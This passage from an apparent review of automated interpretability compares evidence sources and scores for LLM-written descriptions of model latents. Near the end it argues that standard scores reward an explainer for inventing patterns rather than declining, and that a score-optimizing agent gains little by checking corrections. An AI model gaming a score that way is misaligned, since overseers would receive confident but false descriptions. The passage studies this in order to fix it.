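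*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a unit whose activating excerpts or promoted tokens would mislead if seen alone. The unit is active in text about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words related to war. Together, these suggest a unit for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". An explainer that saw only the excerpts would probably write "business competition", and one that saw only the promoted tokens would write "war".

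The researchers had GPT-4o mini write descriptions from three kinds of evidence: excerpts that activate the unit, the tokens that the unit's direction promotes most, or the tokens whose scores changed most when the researchers amplified the unit. For latents in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, descriptions scored 49 percent with excerpts, 57 percent with promoted tokens and 55 percent with tokens from amplification on the output score, which He and colleagues later adopted. Chance is 33 percent.

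Excerpts did better than promoted tokens on the input score, at 86 percent versus 71 percent for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Combining the kinds of evidence improved both the input and output scores. For Gemma 2, the gain was 6 to 10 percent over the best single kind of evidence. This is one of the few remedies in the field that has been measured to help with the failure it was meant to fix.

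Combining the evidence makes descriptions harder to read. Showing the explainer all the evidence worked, and so did joining the separate descriptions end to end. But when the researchers had a language model merge the descriptions into one coherent summary, scores fell in every case. For example, a tidy sentence about business and war may lose the connection that made the two parts useful.

*SAE Interprets MoE* uses a naming rule to make descriptions easier to read. Descriptions of output latents take the form "Say X", or "Don't Say X" for latents that suppress a word, so readers can tell whether a description is about the latent's input or output. The prompt also gives the latent's layer and explains that late layers tend to hold output latents. That hint could cause errors by leading the explainer to describe an ordinary late-layer latent as an output latent.

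### Which changes reduce which failures

Puri and colleagues scored descriptions in ways that roughly match three of the failures, which makes it possible to see what more excerpts and a larger explainer do for each. Clarity, the score based on texts written from the description, is low when a description is too broad. Purity shows whether strong activations occur only on text that fits. A language model judges which ordinary excerpts contain the described concept, and the score is the average precision,

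AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) · pⱼ

where pⱼ and rⱼ are the precision and recall if every excerpt above the jth activation threshold counts as active. A description that covers only one of a latent's uses has low purity. Faithfulness measures how much amplifying the latent increases the described concept in the output. These are the averages for latents in Gemma 2 2B:

| Score | From 5 to 50 sentences shown | From Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o |
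|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Purity | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.66 → 0.73 |
| Faithfulness | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.17 |

Using more sentences or a larger model made descriptions somewhat more precise and complete, but neither improved how well they described the output side. Descriptions made from promoted tokens alone had higher faithfulness, so the other descriptions lacked evidence about outputs.

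The scores also have to be read together. One latent responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "ten years of experience under her belt", but its description was just "belt". Purity was high because the strongly activating excerpts contained the word "belt", but clarity was low because sentences about leather belts didn't activate the latent.

We can only infer how written reasoning affects each kind of failure, because EleutherAI and Choi and colleagues reported overall scores when they tested it and did not count each kind of mistake. Reasoning should help with descriptions that are too broad or too narrow if the excerpts include a case that shows the error. It may also help with latents like 36 if the explainer spells out the marked tokens. It may help with latents like 44 because the explainer could list the days and times in its reasoning and give only the summary in its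 answer.

Reasoning could add invented detail, because each extra step is another chance to notice a coincidence. The reasoning models that Jin and colleagues tested on chess sometimes added constraints of this kind. More checking against the same excerpts shouldn't rule out a surface pattern, since the pattern holds in all of them. Reasoning also shouldn't improve descriptions of output latents much unless the prompt includes output evidence, as it did for EleutherAI's latent that promoted female pronouns.

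More excerpts could also reduce invented detail if they are varied, but more of the same top examples will reinforce the explainer's mistake. The evidence that a stronger explainer helps is mixed. The human test by He and colleagues suggests that newer models write more precise descriptions, but GPT-5 wrote the description about verbs ending in "-s".

Minimal pairs and negative cases are the most direct ways to check a description for a false condition. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent tools for both. Its overall scores didn't improve, but corrections like the one to the "video" latent's description add little to the score on an ordinary detection test, so an agent that optimizes for its score gains little by looking for more.

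### Letting the explainer say that there is no pattern

Another possible remedy is to let the explainer answer "no clear pattern". The experts in *DECODE* had a comparable option and used it often. The annotators in the BERT study had it too, but they still saw patterns in random sentences. It also didn't help with random directions, because the top sentences for those did have something in common.

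The usual scores also give an explainer no reason to decline. Suppose half the test excerpts are active. If the explainer declines, the scorer has nothing to go on and is right about half the time. If the explainer invents something specific and wrong, the scorer rejects nearly every excerpt and is again right half the time. A wrong guess therefore costs nothing, while a lucky one gains up to 50 points, and an explainer trained on this score would learn always to guess. With a gain g for a right description and a penalty c for a wrong one, guessing is worthwhile only if the chance p of being right satisfies

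p > c / (c + g)

so a penalty as large as the gain would make the explainer decline whenever it was less than half sure.

An experiment like the BERT study would show whether explainers can use the option to decline sensibly. Some prompts would contain real activating excerpts, and others would contain random excerpts with random words marked. A good explainer would decline on most of the random sets and few of the real ones. Running it with reasoning on and off would show whether reasoning makes it more likely to decline on the random sets or more likely to invent a pattern for them.
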